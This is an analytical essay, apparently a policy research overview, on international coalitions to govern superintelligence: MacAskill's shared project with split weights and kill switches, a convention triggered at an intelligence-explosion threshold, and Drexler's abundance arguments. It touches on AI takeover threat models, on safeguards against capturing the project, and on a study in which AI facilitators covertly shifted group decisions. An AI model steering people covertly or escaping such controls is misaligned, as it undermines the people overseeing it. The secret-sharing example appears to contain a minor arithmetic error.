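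Outsiders would get more money than influence. Based on its population, India would get roughly 1% of the equity for free, but no votes unless it bought some. If the project made $10 trillion a year in profit, India would receive about $100 billion, or $70 per person. This would be a real benefit, but a majority led by Washington could still decide that India was no longer in good standing. Whether this lack of influence matters depends on the coalition's purpose. Eight partners with working vetoes might be enough to stop one government from controlling superintelligence. For humanity to choose its future collectively, the later, permanent terms would have to be much broader, and the founders would have to agree to dilute their own power.

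### Why Washington would join

MacAskill gives several reasons for the United States to share the project. Its partners would share the cost, guarantee chip supplies and contribute their researchers, some of whom might otherwise stay away because they don't want to help the United States dominate everyone else. Talented Americans who would refuse to work on a purely national project might also join.

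Cost-sharing is the weakest of these. Founders invest in proportion to their equity, and nobody pays for the 10% that goes to countries in good standing. If all the other shares sold, the United States would therefore pay 58% of the cost for 52% of the profit. MacAskill thinks the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The United States would save about $420 billion on that run but give up almost half the returns. A government that was unsure about the returns might find this attractive, but one that expected an intelligence explosion would be better off borrowing the money.

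Secure chip supplies and talent are more persuasive, because money cannot quickly replace either. A president who feared a single AI company might also favor a shared project, just as the American government preferred to make Intelsat an international body partly because it did not want AT&T to control the network.

MacAskill thinks an agreement is more likely if American leaders take an intelligence explosion seriously, because they would then pay far more for a successful project and other countries' threats would be more plausible. But he thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as about as important as electricity or the internet, in which case they would mostly care about costs.

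In the second situation, though, leaders who expect an explosion also have more to gain by going alone, since whoever controls the project may end up controlling everything else. MacAskill replies that the plan asks little of them because the United States would still make most decisions, so small inducements and only moderately credible threats might be enough. But if the United States gives up so little, its partners get little protection, and the few decisions it does give up are the ones that would matter most to a government that wanted to rule.

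### Whether the threats are credible

The partners could threaten to withhold chip-making machines, sell them to China, close their markets to American AI, or forbid their citizens to work on American projects. MacAskill also mentions cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war. He admits many of these seem unlikely today, but argues that governments facing total disempowerment may behave very differently.

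An embargo is the most plausible threat. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, but refusing to sell new ones would take a long time to affect chip production. Taiwan, whose company TSMC makes the chips, could act faster, but MacAskill's plan excludes it from the founding group. MacAskill and Hadshar noted in 2025 that the threat also weakens once the United States has enough chips or can make them at home. A supplier that waited for proof of an intelligence explosion could easily act too late.

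If the partners threatened to supply China instead, they would undermine the monopoly they were trying to join, and Washington could respond by withdrawing military protection. The partners could also threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European company that now has most of the market for large passenger jets. But Airbus took decades to overtake Boeing, and Europe took nine years after the first Intelsat agreement to decide to build Ariane.

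These threats are more credible if the partners prepare them together and early. A country that cuts off supplies alone risks retaliation, and the other partners can take its business. If all eight agree on terms in advance, they can share the losses, which is a good reason for MacAskill's advice to form the group before approaching Washington.

### Whether the safeguards would survive an American defection

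The United States could decide to take over the project after its partners have joined. In 2025, MacAskill and Hadshar left open whether anyone could enforce commitments on a member that had gained a decisive strategic advantage. The split weights and kill switches in the new plan are meant to address this problem.

For the weights, MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method in cryptography. Suppose the decryption key is a number S. A computer chooses five other numbers at random and builds the curve

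f(x) = S + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

It then gives each of the nine founders one point on the curve. Any six points determine the whole curve, including S, its value at x = 0. Five points reveal nothing about S if the computer does its arithmetic with remainders from division by a large prime number. This matches the voting rule, which requires six founders to agree.

Splitting the key protects stored copies of the model much better than copies in use. A computer needs readable weights to run the model, so somebody has to combine the key, and from then on anyone who controls the machine may be able to copy the weights. Specialised chips can keep data encrypted until it reaches the processor. But half the machines would be in the United States, and a government that has physical access to the hardware and can compel the engineers is about the hardest attacker to keep out.

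The plan also leaves unclear whether each founder could use the kill switches alone or only together with the others. If each could act alone, a single hostile or compromised government could shut down the project whenever it liked. If the founders had to act together, the United States could refuse. Either way, the other founders would have to discover a U.S. defection and use the switches before American engineers disconnected them.

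MacAskill suspects the United States would reject them anyway. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he mentions a milder alternative from Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. This is easier to enforce because the partners need no access to US territory. But if the United States owned half the chips, it would keep them after its partners destroyed theirs. If the whole project was three to ten times larger than any training run that would otherwise have happened, the American half would be 1.5 to 5 times larger than that run. That might be enough for an intelligence explosion driven mostly by better software.

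These measures would work best early on, while the United States still needed new chips and foreign help and losing half the project would set it back considerably. They would do much less once it had copied a system able to improve itself. The deadline for permanent terms, five years after AGI, would also give the partners little protection by then, because five years is a long time in an intelligence explosion and the United States could prolong the talks, as it had wanted to do with Intelsat. An earlier trigger, such as the first system able to automate most AI research, would let the partners renegotiate while they still had something to withhold.

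### Whether a monopoly makes seizure easier

The plan gathers money, chips and talent into one project and stops its members from running rival projects. It therefore carries the same danger as any consortium. If someone captured the project, nobody outside it could resist them.

MacAskill's main reply is that a monopoly would give the project a clear lead, so it could slow down or pause for months during an intelligence explosion and develop safer uses of AI before more dangerous ones. He also argues that a group of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, because each fears domination by the others and few of their leaders want to be dictators.

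Some made-up numbers illustrate how strong this second argument is and what it depends on. Suppose each founding government has a 10% chance, independently of the others, of falling to a leader who wants to seize permanent power. A purely American project then has a 10% chance of ending up under such a leader. If the safeguards hold, a would-be dictator in Washington needs at least five like-minded partners, and the chance of that is about 1 in 23,000. The real figure would be much higher, because political movements spread between countries and Washington could bribe or threaten governments without such ambitions, but the gain would still be large.

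But if the safeguards fail, the American leader gains a monopoly and needs no partners. Suppose a dictator who controlled a national project would dominate the world 30% of the time, because foreign rivals might stop him, and one who captured a monopoly would do so 90% of the time. The shared project then reduces the danger only if its safeguards fail in less than a third of attempts. Kill switches that the US government can disconnect might not be that reliable.

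The project would also need internal protections against capture. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends auditors beyond ordinary government oversight, a risk-monitoring team separate from the managers, and plans for responding to an internal power grab. Under MacAskill's draft, the AI's instructions also could not include loyalty to any single country or person. The international structure could make such rules more effective, because a Japanese or German auditor with full access could raise the alarm abroad even if an American auditor gave in to American pressure.

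The founders could also narrow the monopoly. Forethought argues in a companion note that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to automate AI research, and encourage useful ones such as forecasting. Companies could then keep competing in most of the market, and more of the world would already have strong AI systems if the central project went wrong. Forethought is unsure whether this is technically feasible. A model good at programming and mathematics is probably already useful for AI research, so the dangerous capabilities would be hard to separate from the useful ones.

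MacAskill has become less sure of the plan since he wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly, because the world would have less need for extra time to prepare, and several well-regulated companies could check each other. He still tentatively prefers an international project, and is more confident that someone should design a good one in advance, in case political opinion suddenly changes and governments want it.

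## A convention called when an intelligence explosion begins

MacAskill's shared project needs governments that want to negotiate, and nobody knows when they will. In *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (Forethought, January 2026), he also proposes deciding in advance when talks would start. The United States would promise to stop frontier development for a month once AI reaches an agreed threshold, and to hold a conference on what to do next.

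### The plan and its moment

The plan has four steps:

1. A threshold, defined beforehand, marks the start of the intelligence explosion. AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic statistics serve as guidelines, but a panel of leading experts decides whether AI has crossed it.
2. The United States pauses frontier AI development for one month and convenes the convention.
3. Other countries may send delegates if they verifiably pause too and avoid aggressive steps such as stealing model weights.
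4. The delegates draft treaties on matters that have little or no regulation.

MacAskill wants one convention to address a wide range of problems because they will arrive together and separate treaties might conflict. Its agenda would include limits on further AI development, new weapons of mass destruction, the rights of digital minds, and the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. It would also cover resources that suddenly become valuable, such as solar power in space. He would let other countries contribute while the United States probably kept the final say, because he thinks a more ambitious arrangement is much less feasible.

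Most countries have no frontier development to pause, so the condition for attending is demanding mainly for China. Large training runs would be fairly easy to rule out. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, written by researchers who favour a much longer halt, says that training a model well beyond today's best would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. A country would therefore gain little by cheating for four weeks. But existing AI systems could spend the month designing better training methods, and this would look much like ordinary use. In an intelligence explosion, that work might matter more than any single training run, so the pause would have to cover it.

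MacAskill wants the threshold to be late enough that leaders can see an explosion coming and use AI to help them deliberate, but early enough that AI takeover is not yet a serious risk and no country is far more powerful than the rest. At that point, other governments could still threaten to steal model weights, withhold essential equipment or even use nuclear weapons. On the timing condition, the plan fixes the date of recognition and allows only a month for negotiation.

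There may be no date that meets both requirements, because the capability that finally convinces leaders could also give its owner a decisive advantage. The AI advice is less helpful if it comes from systems built by the country that everyone else is trying to restrain. Delegations would probably want their own models, even if those were some months behind.

### Two timelines

Suppose an intelligence explosion consists of ten doublings of capability, a rise of about 1,000 times. Capability doubles every week in one scenario and every ten weeks in the other, so the explosion takes either ten weeks or nearly two years. The panel needs two weeks to decide, and the delegates need another two to assemble, at which point the pause starts. The treaties then take 17 weeks to come into force, as the UN Charter did in 1945.

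| Event | Week | Capability if it doubles weekly | Capability if it doubles every ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI crosses the threshold | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The panel declares it | 2 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Delegates meet and the pause begins | 4 | 16 | 1.3 |
| Delegates sign and the pause ends | 8 | 16 | 1.3 |
| The treaties take effect | 25 | 1,000 | 4.3 |

In the fast version, by the time the delegates meet, the leader's AI is 16 times as capable as it was at the threshold. The explosion ends in week 14, eleven weeks before the treaties take effect. MacAskill suggests that the pause could start automatically. If it started with the panel's announcement, capability would stop at 4 times the threshold level, but half of the month-long pause would be over before the delegates arrived.

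He thinks an explosion over days or weeks is very unlikely and expects one that builds up over some months or a few years. Others are less sure. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises a September 2026 paper warning that automated research could compress years of progress into "months or less". According to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026), the signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic.

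The two-year version suits the plan much better, because the treaties would take effect with nearly eight doublings still to come. But capability would grow by only 7% a week, so no particular week would stand out as the start of the explosion. MacAskill counts this in the plan's favour, since an official threshold would turn a gradual change into an event that politicians and campaigners could respond to. The delegates would also need to meet again, because their rules would have to cover AI about 240 times as capable as the systems they had when the treaties took effect, and the leader would have a year and a half to become powerful enough to break its promises.

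In both versions, the month-long pause would end well before the treaties became binding. Continuing it until then would make it last 21 weeks in total. MacAskill allows for an extension, but the United States would have to agree to it.

### What happened in San Francisco

MacAskill cites the founding of the United Nations as a precedent for the convention. Countries earned membership partly by joining the war against Germany and Japan, and the United States wrote most of the Charter. In his view, the UN came close to meaningful global governance but fell short.

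The San Francisco conference lasted two months, from 25 April to 26 June 1945, but it started from a nearly complete text. Leo Pasvolsky, an official at the US State Department, had begun planning in 1939. His subcommittee met 45 times in nine months, according to van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter*. By the end of 1943 the American draft had a small council with vetoes for the great powers, an assembly of all members, a secretariat and a court. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China agreed on most of it in 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington. American accounts understate Britain's contribution because Britain let the United States take the credit to keep American opinion favourable.

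A one-month convention is therefore realistic only if governments arrive with drafts. MacAskill expects them to, since drafts are often prepared before a country adopts a new constitution. But he wants to wait so that delegates can use AI advice and clearer knowledge, and drafts written years earlier would benefit from neither. The UN Charter has a similar weakness. Delegates signed it less than three weeks before the first atomic test, and it contains no rules on atomic weapons.

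Herbert Evatt, Australia's minister for external affairs, became the main voice of the smaller states. Dee finds in *Dr H.V. Evatt and the Negotiation of the United Nations Charter* that 26 of Australia's 38 formal amendments either succeeded at least in principle or were dropped because other changes made them unnecessary. The smaller states won the General Assembly the right to discuss anything within the scope of the Charter. Evatt also obtained regular reports on conditions in colonies and a commitment on full employment.

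They won almost nothing on the veto. Evatt accepted that the great powers needed a veto over the use of force, since they would do the fighting, but he did not want it to apply to mediation or other means of peaceful settlement. His amendment lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions, as he reported to his acting prime minister in *Evatt to Chifley* (1945). Belgium, Canada and India abstained although they had backed his general position. If all the abstainers had voted with him, he would have won 25 to 20.

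Even that might not have helped, because the great powers had made clear that there would be no UN without the veto. James (2024), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, describes how Tom Connally, an American senator, tore up a copy of the draft in front of the delegates to make the point. The smaller states did better when the great powers disagreed. They asked 23 questions about how the veto would work, and the Soviet Union replied that a veto could block even the discussion of a dispute. Stalin gave up that position after the Americans objected.

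The veto did get the countries that mattered most to join. James shows that American senators, as well as Stalin, wanted it. The Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations, but it approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2. However, the veto also means that the Security Council can't act against a permanent member or anyone that member protects. According to research James cites, a veto or the threat of one is often why the UN has failed to respond to mass atrocities.

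The permanent members can also keep their veto indefinitely, because any one of them can block an amendment to the Charter. Evatt had proposed that amendments require the agreement of only three of the five. A review conference scheduled for 1955 never took place, and the few amendments since have only made room for more members. A promise to improve the AI treaties later could easily go unfulfilled too.

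If an AI convention followed this model, the United States could veto the enforcement of treaties meant mainly to restrain it. Article 51 of the Charter is a more useful precedent. The Dumbarton Oaks draft had forbidden regional enforcement without the Council's permission, and Latin American countries and Australia objected. The new article let members defend themselves, alone or together, until the Council acted, according to the encyclopedia entry *United Nations Conference*. An AI treaty could similarly let members withhold chips and chip-making machines from a violator without waiting for a vote.

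### Whether the United States would stop

One objection is that a country that expects to gain everything by continuing has little reason to pause. MacAskill replies that a pause lowers the risk that others steal its models, interrupt its supplies or attack first. He also expects political leaders to feel uneasy, because they hold power now and an intelligence explosion might change that. And he thinks both ideology and national interest influence them.

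These are decent reasons to pause for one month. Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month American lead over China suggests that the United States could do so and stay ahead, and a pause covering all American companies would not change their ranking. Laggards might use the month to steal model weights, though MacAskill thinks most would gain more by attending the convention. A five-month pause would be much harder to accept unless China had verifiably stopped too.

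Neither government seems close to making such a promise. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, from November 2026, says that the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. One American president could also make the promise and leave a later president to carry it out.

MacAskill suggests that AI researchers could hold the government to its commitment to the convention by agreeing to stop work if it broke its word. This threat would be strong today but weak when an intelligence explosion begins, because that is when AI can do the researchers' jobs. GovAI cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision.

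The commitment problem would remain even if the United States paused and signed. MacAskill answers that the United States may keep the treaties anyway, or that the delegates could agree on guarantees, such as routing all further development through an international project. Only guarantees would help against a government that wanted to dominate, and they would probably have to be physical, like the kill switches in his Intelsat for AGI. Engineers could hardly install such controls in a month, so the controls would need to be in place when the delegates met. Forethought says it is unclear whether enforcement would work in practice.

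Some critics want governments to act before any threshold is reached. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants them to ban superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". MacAskill considers early regulation the most compelling alternative to his plan, but argues that it would lose the benefits of AI advice and wider political support. He also expects a planned convention to encourage earlier regulation, but it could instead give a reluctant government an excuse to postpone all regulation until the panel declares that the threshold has been reached.

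### What could serve as a trigger

A reader of MacAskill's note pointed out that the explosion might never come, or that the panel might announce one that isn't happening. The reader also worried that governments would neglect the dangers of gradual progress while they waited, and that some countries might promise large concessions because they never expected to have to deliver them. Such promises would be easier to obtain but also easier to break.

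A false alarm would delay progress by a month and make the next call somewhat less credible, but missing an intelligence explosion could deprive other countries of their last chance to bargain. The threshold for calling a convention should therefore be fairly low, and the plan should allow for several conventions, whereas MacAskill describes only one.

None of the obvious measures is enough alone. Economic statistics are too slow, since a ten-week surge could be over before the first growth figures for that quarter came out. Investment mostly reflects what investors expect. Epoch AI's index of public models rises by a little over one point a month, so even if that pace doubled, it would probably take months to distinguish the change from measurement error.

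The share of research that AI performs changes faster. Anthropic's figure rose from 1% to 26% in five months. But that share is a poor measure of the pace of progress, and each company would be reporting its own figure, even though the result could shut down its development for a month.

OpenAI proposed another kind of threshold on 30 November 2026. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants industry-wide limits on capability, which would rise as safeguards improve. The first would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. One of the suggested measures is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

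perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of pieces of text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. Perplexity has no pass mark that every new model soon reaches, and a developer can calculate it before release. But comparisons are fair only if all models are tested on the same unseen text, divided in the same way. A developer can also make a model much better at research through later training or better tools without lowering its perplexity. Perplexity is therefore a poor warning sign of an intelligence explosion, though OpenAI didn't propose it for that purpose.

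A better trigger would be the pace of progress itself. For example, the panel could act when a developer achieves in three months what previously took a year. If capability had been doubling once a year, the two-year explosion would meet this test after about ten weeks, and the ten-week surge would meet it after about one week. A single breakthrough could also meet the test, which is tolerable if false alarms do little harm.

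The panel would need regular access to unreleased models, because public scores arrive too late. It would also need to be independent of the US government, since a president who wanted to avoid the pause could otherwise appoint experts who would never declare the threshold crossed. The Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* calls for a global observatory to track progress and give early warnings, and the observatory might be a more neutral home for the panel. But it would depend on American companies for access, and in the faster timeline capability would quadruple during a two-week delay.

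## Coalitions held together by shared gains

MacAskill's shared project and his convention both have to overcome the leading country's temptation to go it alone, which seems to grow with the gains it expects from AI. But Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that if AI is about to make everyone far richer, an actor that tries to take everything risks losing an enormous gain for the sake of a somewhat larger one.

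### Why growth could weaken the motive to fight

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) imagines two parties that each hold half of all resources. If the total is fixed, one can gain only at the other's expense. Growth of 50% changes little, because a party that took 90% of the new total would leave the other with less than a third of its original holding. If the total grows a thousandfold, the remaining 10% is 200 times that holding. Drexler calls outcomes in which everyone gains on that scale "Paretotopia", after the Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off.

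Ordinary growth is too slow to produce such a choice. Drexler's 2024 essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, puts it at around 3.5% a year, and at that rate a thousandfold increase takes two centuries. The argument applies only if AI brings the increase within the period today's leaders plan for, and they believe beforehand that it will. In 2018 Drexler thought the idea was too strange for official policy. He wanted experts from rival countries to draft agreements in unofficial talks, so that the drafts would be ready when events discredited the old assumptions.

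Drexler measures value by the logarithm of resources, so each doubling is worth the same. For a party that holds half of the total, 50% growth is worth 0.41 if its share stays the same, and raising that share to 90% is worth another 0.59. Thousandfold growth is worth 6.9, while the larger share still adds only 0.59. The party wants the larger share as much as before, but it has far more to lose if a fight spoils the growth.

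The 2024 essay goes further and claims that the larger share would itself seem less attractive. It says that most people living on $100,000 a year would care much more about reaching $200,000 than about getting $200 million when they could have $100 million. That is plausible for personal consumption but less obviously true of governments, whose ambitions can grow with their means.

A simple gamble shows how much depends on what an actor values. Suppose an actor holds a fraction s of all resources, and the total is about to grow by a factor of G. It can share the growth and keep its fraction, or it can try to take everything. If it tries and fails, it stays where it was and gets none of the growth. With logarithmic value, trying is better if the chance of success exceeds

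ln G / ln(G/s)

With linear value, where twice the resources are worth exactly twice as much, the chance has to exceed

s(G − 1)/(G − s)

The table gives the chance of success above which the actor does better by trying to take everything.

| Share held now | Logarithmic, total doubles | Logarithmic, total grows 1,000-fold | Linear, total doubles | Linear, total grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
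| 50% | 50% | 91% | 33% | 50% |
| 10% | 23% | 75% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 13% | 60% | 0.5% | 1% |

For an actor with half of everything and logarithmic values, abundance raises the threshold from 50% to 91%. With linear values, abundance raises it only from 33% to 50%, and further growth cannot raise it above 50%. A person's wish for comfort is probably close to logarithmic. A leader who wants to spread a religion, or an AI system that pursues some quantity without limit, may value the last unit of resources as much as the first.

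The lower rows are a problem for Drexler's argument even if values are logarithmic. A company with 1% of the world's resources would get 1% of the growth by sharing and a hundred times as much by seizing the rest. Such a company would normally have no chance against everybody else, but AI might give a small actor a chance of success much larger than its share of the world's wealth. Abundance would then do less to restrain it.

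If growth is very large, a coalition would have to offer each actor that values resources linearly a share at least about as large as that actor's chance of taking everything. This is possible in principle because only one actor can succeed, so the true chances add up to no more than 100%. But if two rivals each believe they have a 70% chance, their demands add up to 140% and no division satisfies both.

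An actor whose attempt fails may also lose more than the growth. Drexler makes the same point when he says that greed brings risk. If failure destroyed 90% of what the actor already had, an actor with half of everything and logarithmic values would need an 81% chance of success to justify the attempt when resources double, and a 93% chance when they grow a thousandfold. In this version, possible losses from war account for most of the threshold, and the greater abundance adds only 12 percentage points.

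### Power, rank and mutual security

Some actors want to be ahead of others. In his talk, Drexler partly accommodates them by preserving relative wealth, so that billionaires build starships while the poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. This might satisfy people who want to keep their rank, but it offers nothing to those who want to raise it. If an actor cares only about its share of the total, and a failed attempt to seize control would leave both sides where they were, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

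The 2024 essay concedes that the desire for power over others remains a problem, and connects it to security. Even a government with no wish to dominate may fear a neighbour whose resources have grown a thousandfold. Drexler writes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of his essays, that abundance addresses motivation but not security.

His answer is that AI could make every major power safe from attack at the same time. In *Coercive Cooperation* he illustrates the choice with made-up payoffs. The table shows one state's payoffs.

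| | Rival cooperates | Rival seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 95 | −100 |
| Seek domination | 100 | 100 or −100 |

Drexler says that informed and rational states would cooperate if they had confidence in each other. That confidence matters because, under his own numbers, each state does better by seeking domination whatever the other does. If the rival cooperates, seeking domination brings 100 instead of 95. If the rival seeks domination, doing the same brings an even chance of winning instead of certain defeat. Yet both states would prefer 95 to an even chance of ruin.

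Verification could change this. Suppose inspectors sometimes catch a cheat early enough to turn its attempt into an even contest, which is worth 0 on average. Cheating is then better than cooperating only if they catch fewer than 5% of attempts. Even poor inspectors would therefore be enough to deter cheating, provided that winning is worth only slightly more than cooperating. Drexler admits in a footnote that this small gap may understate the joy of crushing an enemy or recovering sacred territory. If winning were worth 200, the inspectors would have to catch at least 70% of attempts.

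Drexler also wants to make attacks fail. He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which the weapons one state buys for its own protection frighten another. The dilemma eases if states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and if defence has the advantage. According to *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, AI-driven industry could produce enough defensive systems to neutralise existing offensive weapons. Each system wouldn't need to cost less than the weapon it counters, because states would build far more defensive systems.

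This works only if nobody builds offensive weapons on the same scale, so a verified agreement has to come first. Some defences also help an attacker. A shield that stopped most missiles would let its owner strike first and survive the weakened reply. The governments would have to agree on the order in which each builds its shield and gives up its missiles. The Baruch Plan ran into much the same difficulty.

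Drexler doesn't expect governments to change course soon. He wants them to have plans ready for when the uncertainty of an AI arms race eventually frightens them enough to do so. Until then they would go on competing, so his plan doesn't cover the most dangerous period. He accepts that a power confident of winning could provoke a first strike in that period, and Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* adds that a state might attack to prevent an AI takeover that was never technically possible.

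If a rival rejects the pivot, Drexler proposes that the first state press the rival through diplomacy and warnings about where the race is heading. If the rival understands the offer and still refuses, he regards this as a sign of hostile intent, which would justify further military preparation. This rule is risky because a rival might honestly doubt that the defences would work, and would find it hard to tell this kind of pressure from the usual kind.

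### Losing control without a conqueror

A world that avoids domination can still lose the ability to choose its future. Companies and governments in close competition may hand more and more decisions to AI systems because those that hold back fall behind. They may also stop spending on anything that does not help them compete, including much of what makes life worth living. Each step makes sense for whoever takes it, and nobody can stop the process alone. A coalition that guards only against a would-be dictator does nothing to prevent this competitive erosion.

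Suppose two communities start out equal. One reinvests everything it can and grows by 50% a year. The other spends more on its people's enjoyment and grows by 40%. The first is twice as large as the second after ten years and about ten times as large after 33.

The slower community's survival depends largely on the balance of offence and defence. If it can hold off an attacker that spends ten times as much, it is safe for about 33 years. If it also allies with nine similar communities, it gains another 33 years. A fixed defensive advantage therefore only postpones the danger, unless the faster community's growth slows.

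Cooperation may itself be a competitive advantage, because people who trust each other spend less on lawyers, guards and spies. If joining a coalition raised the slower community's growth by ten percentage points, that community would lose nothing by living well. Habits such as honesty and tolerance would then survive because they make cooperation cheaper. This hopeful argument covers only the values that help a community compete, which may not include leisure or caring for people who produce nothing.

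The two dangers are also hard to reduce at the same time, because stopping ruinous competition requires an authority strong enough to be worth capturing.

### The cost of reaching agreement

One response to both dangers is a coalition of people and AI systems that keeps finding agreements that benefit every member, with each agreement helping to provide the resources for the next. The coalition would use some of the gains for defences, which make it harder to attack, and some for members-only benefits, which make it more attractive to join.

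Such agreements are often possible in theory but never made. The economist Ronald Coase attributed this to the cost of making a deal, which can exceed the gains from it. For a coalition of this kind, it helps to divide that cost into four parts.

| Cost | What the parties have to do | Tools that might make it cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Establish the facts and what a deal would change | Prediction markets, shared databases, computing on encrypted data |
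| Deliberation | Work out what they want | AI interviews that draw out preferences |
| Bargaining | Find terms that all accept and divide the gains | AI delegates, neutral mediators |
| Enforcement | Check that members comply, and respond if they don't | Tamper-evident sensors, secure chips, confidential auditors |

In the essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, describes what everyday life might look like if AI made bargaining easy. Each person would have an AI advocate that knows their preferences. A delivery truck's agent could pay a street's residents for the fumes or choose another route. The agents of 10,000 people near a planned factory could instantly form a union and name a joint price for the pollution. Krier thinks the same methods could eventually extend to national public goods and perhaps to disputes between states.

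He acknowledges that someone must first decide whether the factory has a right to pollute or the residents have a right to clean air. Bargaining works from either starting point, but the choice affects who ends up richer. The equivalent question for AI is whether a country may build superintelligence unless others pay it to stop, or must first buy their consent. A coalition would have to settle this politically before any agent could bargain about it, and the leading country would presumably insist on the right to build.

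Krier also says a terrorist with a pathogen is not a bargaining partner, and that his system needs a state to enforce contracts and forbid catastrophic risks. He cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that a commitment problem also arises between rulers and the people they govern, and hopes public records and automated audits would make the consequences of breaking a promise more severe. States would still face a commitment problem with each other even if bargaining took no money or effort.

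Enforcement was also the weak point of the alliances against Qin, and easier bargaining would have helped Qin break them up. A state leading in AI, with good negotiating agents, could make every coalition member a tailored private offer on the same day.

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* takes this danger seriously. It describes six tools, roughly in order of how feasible they are today:

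- a facilitator that interviews a group's members privately and proposes decisions they could all accept
- delegates that negotiate for each party through a neutral mediator
- an automated arbitrator for disputes
- matchmaking between people who would benefit from cooperating
- automated checks of an institution's public claims against its internal records
- confidential auditors that verify compliance without revealing secrets.

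The same tools could help companies fix prices or help a small group plan a coup. Forethought expects the benefits to outweigh these risks, but says that depends on which versions people build and who gets them first.

People could still gain by lying to a neutral mediator. Suppose a seller would accept $40 for something a buyer values at $60, and the mediator splits the difference at $50. If the buyer claims to value it at only $45, the price falls to $42.50. But if the seller also exaggerates and asks for at least $55, the two miss a deal that would have helped both. Forethought accepts that no design removes this temptation entirely without giving up some good deals, but it hopes for mediators that make lying rarely worthwhile.

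Delegates and facilitators would help meet the timing condition by letting a coalition form faster, and confidential auditors would help by making verification quicker to set up. But the auditors come last on Forethought's list, because high-stakes uses need more reliability than present systems have. Forethought also expects diplomacy to adopt these tools more slowly than business does. The tools may therefore come into use last for the kind of agreement that a coalition of states needs most.

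### How well AI negotiators work so far

AI systems can already strike simple deals for people. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which AI agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. After a short interview with its owner, each agent bargained without further instructions and had $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The owners generally considered the deals fair, though one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

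In parallel runs, Anthropic secretly gave some employees a weaker model to bargain for them. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. The people with weaker agents did not notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals averaged 4.05 with the stronger model and 4.06 with the weaker one. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

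This is worrying for a coalition in which a few countries have the best models, because the others could accept poor terms and feel satisfied with them, at least until the results became obvious. The experiment provides little evidence about enforcement, because the traders were colleagues who would soon meet in person to hand over the goods.

Evidence on mediation is more mixed. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared AI mediators with human novices. The AI reduced negative emotion significantly more and suggested more trade-offs, but there was only marginal evidence that it helped people find larger joint gains. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) tested AI preparation for a mediation between roommates. Participants reported results broadly comparable to those of professional human mediators, but these were short-term impressions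 of a small dispute. Neither study resembles a negotiation between hostile governments.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) describes two studies in which 879 people, in groups of three, decided how to divide real donations among charities. Some AI facilitators shifted a charity's share by up to 5.5 percentage points without changing the overall level of agreement. Participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the AI steered them. If a coalition used a facilitator built by one of its members, a bias of that size could go unnoticed while confidence in the process rose.

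Larger tests may follow. Obadia (2026) sets out a programme at ARIA, a British public research agency, on AI agents that negotiate and verify agreements for people. How faithfully these agents serve the people they represent depends partly on who builds them. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter on AI agents in markets, points out that firms will design and profit from these agents. A government would have good reason to worry about an agent's loyalty if it hired the agent from a foreign company to negotiate with that company's home government.

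### AI systems as members

The coalition would need AI systems to do much of its work, and some of those systems might become far more capable than any person. There are several reasons why they might cooperate with people even if they had goals of their own:

- Trade with the coalition would give them resources and skills that they lacked.
- An attack on a well-defended coalition would be costly and might fail.
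- Space contains so much matter and energy that expanding elsewhere might be easier than fighting over the Earth.
- A system that built a more capable successor could not be sure that the successor would share its goals, so it might prefer to improve its tools and partnerships.

Foresight Institute compares the arrangement to the separation of powers in the US Constitution. As long as each AI system is a small player among many, it benefits from rules that let it use the others' work, and the others can restrain it.

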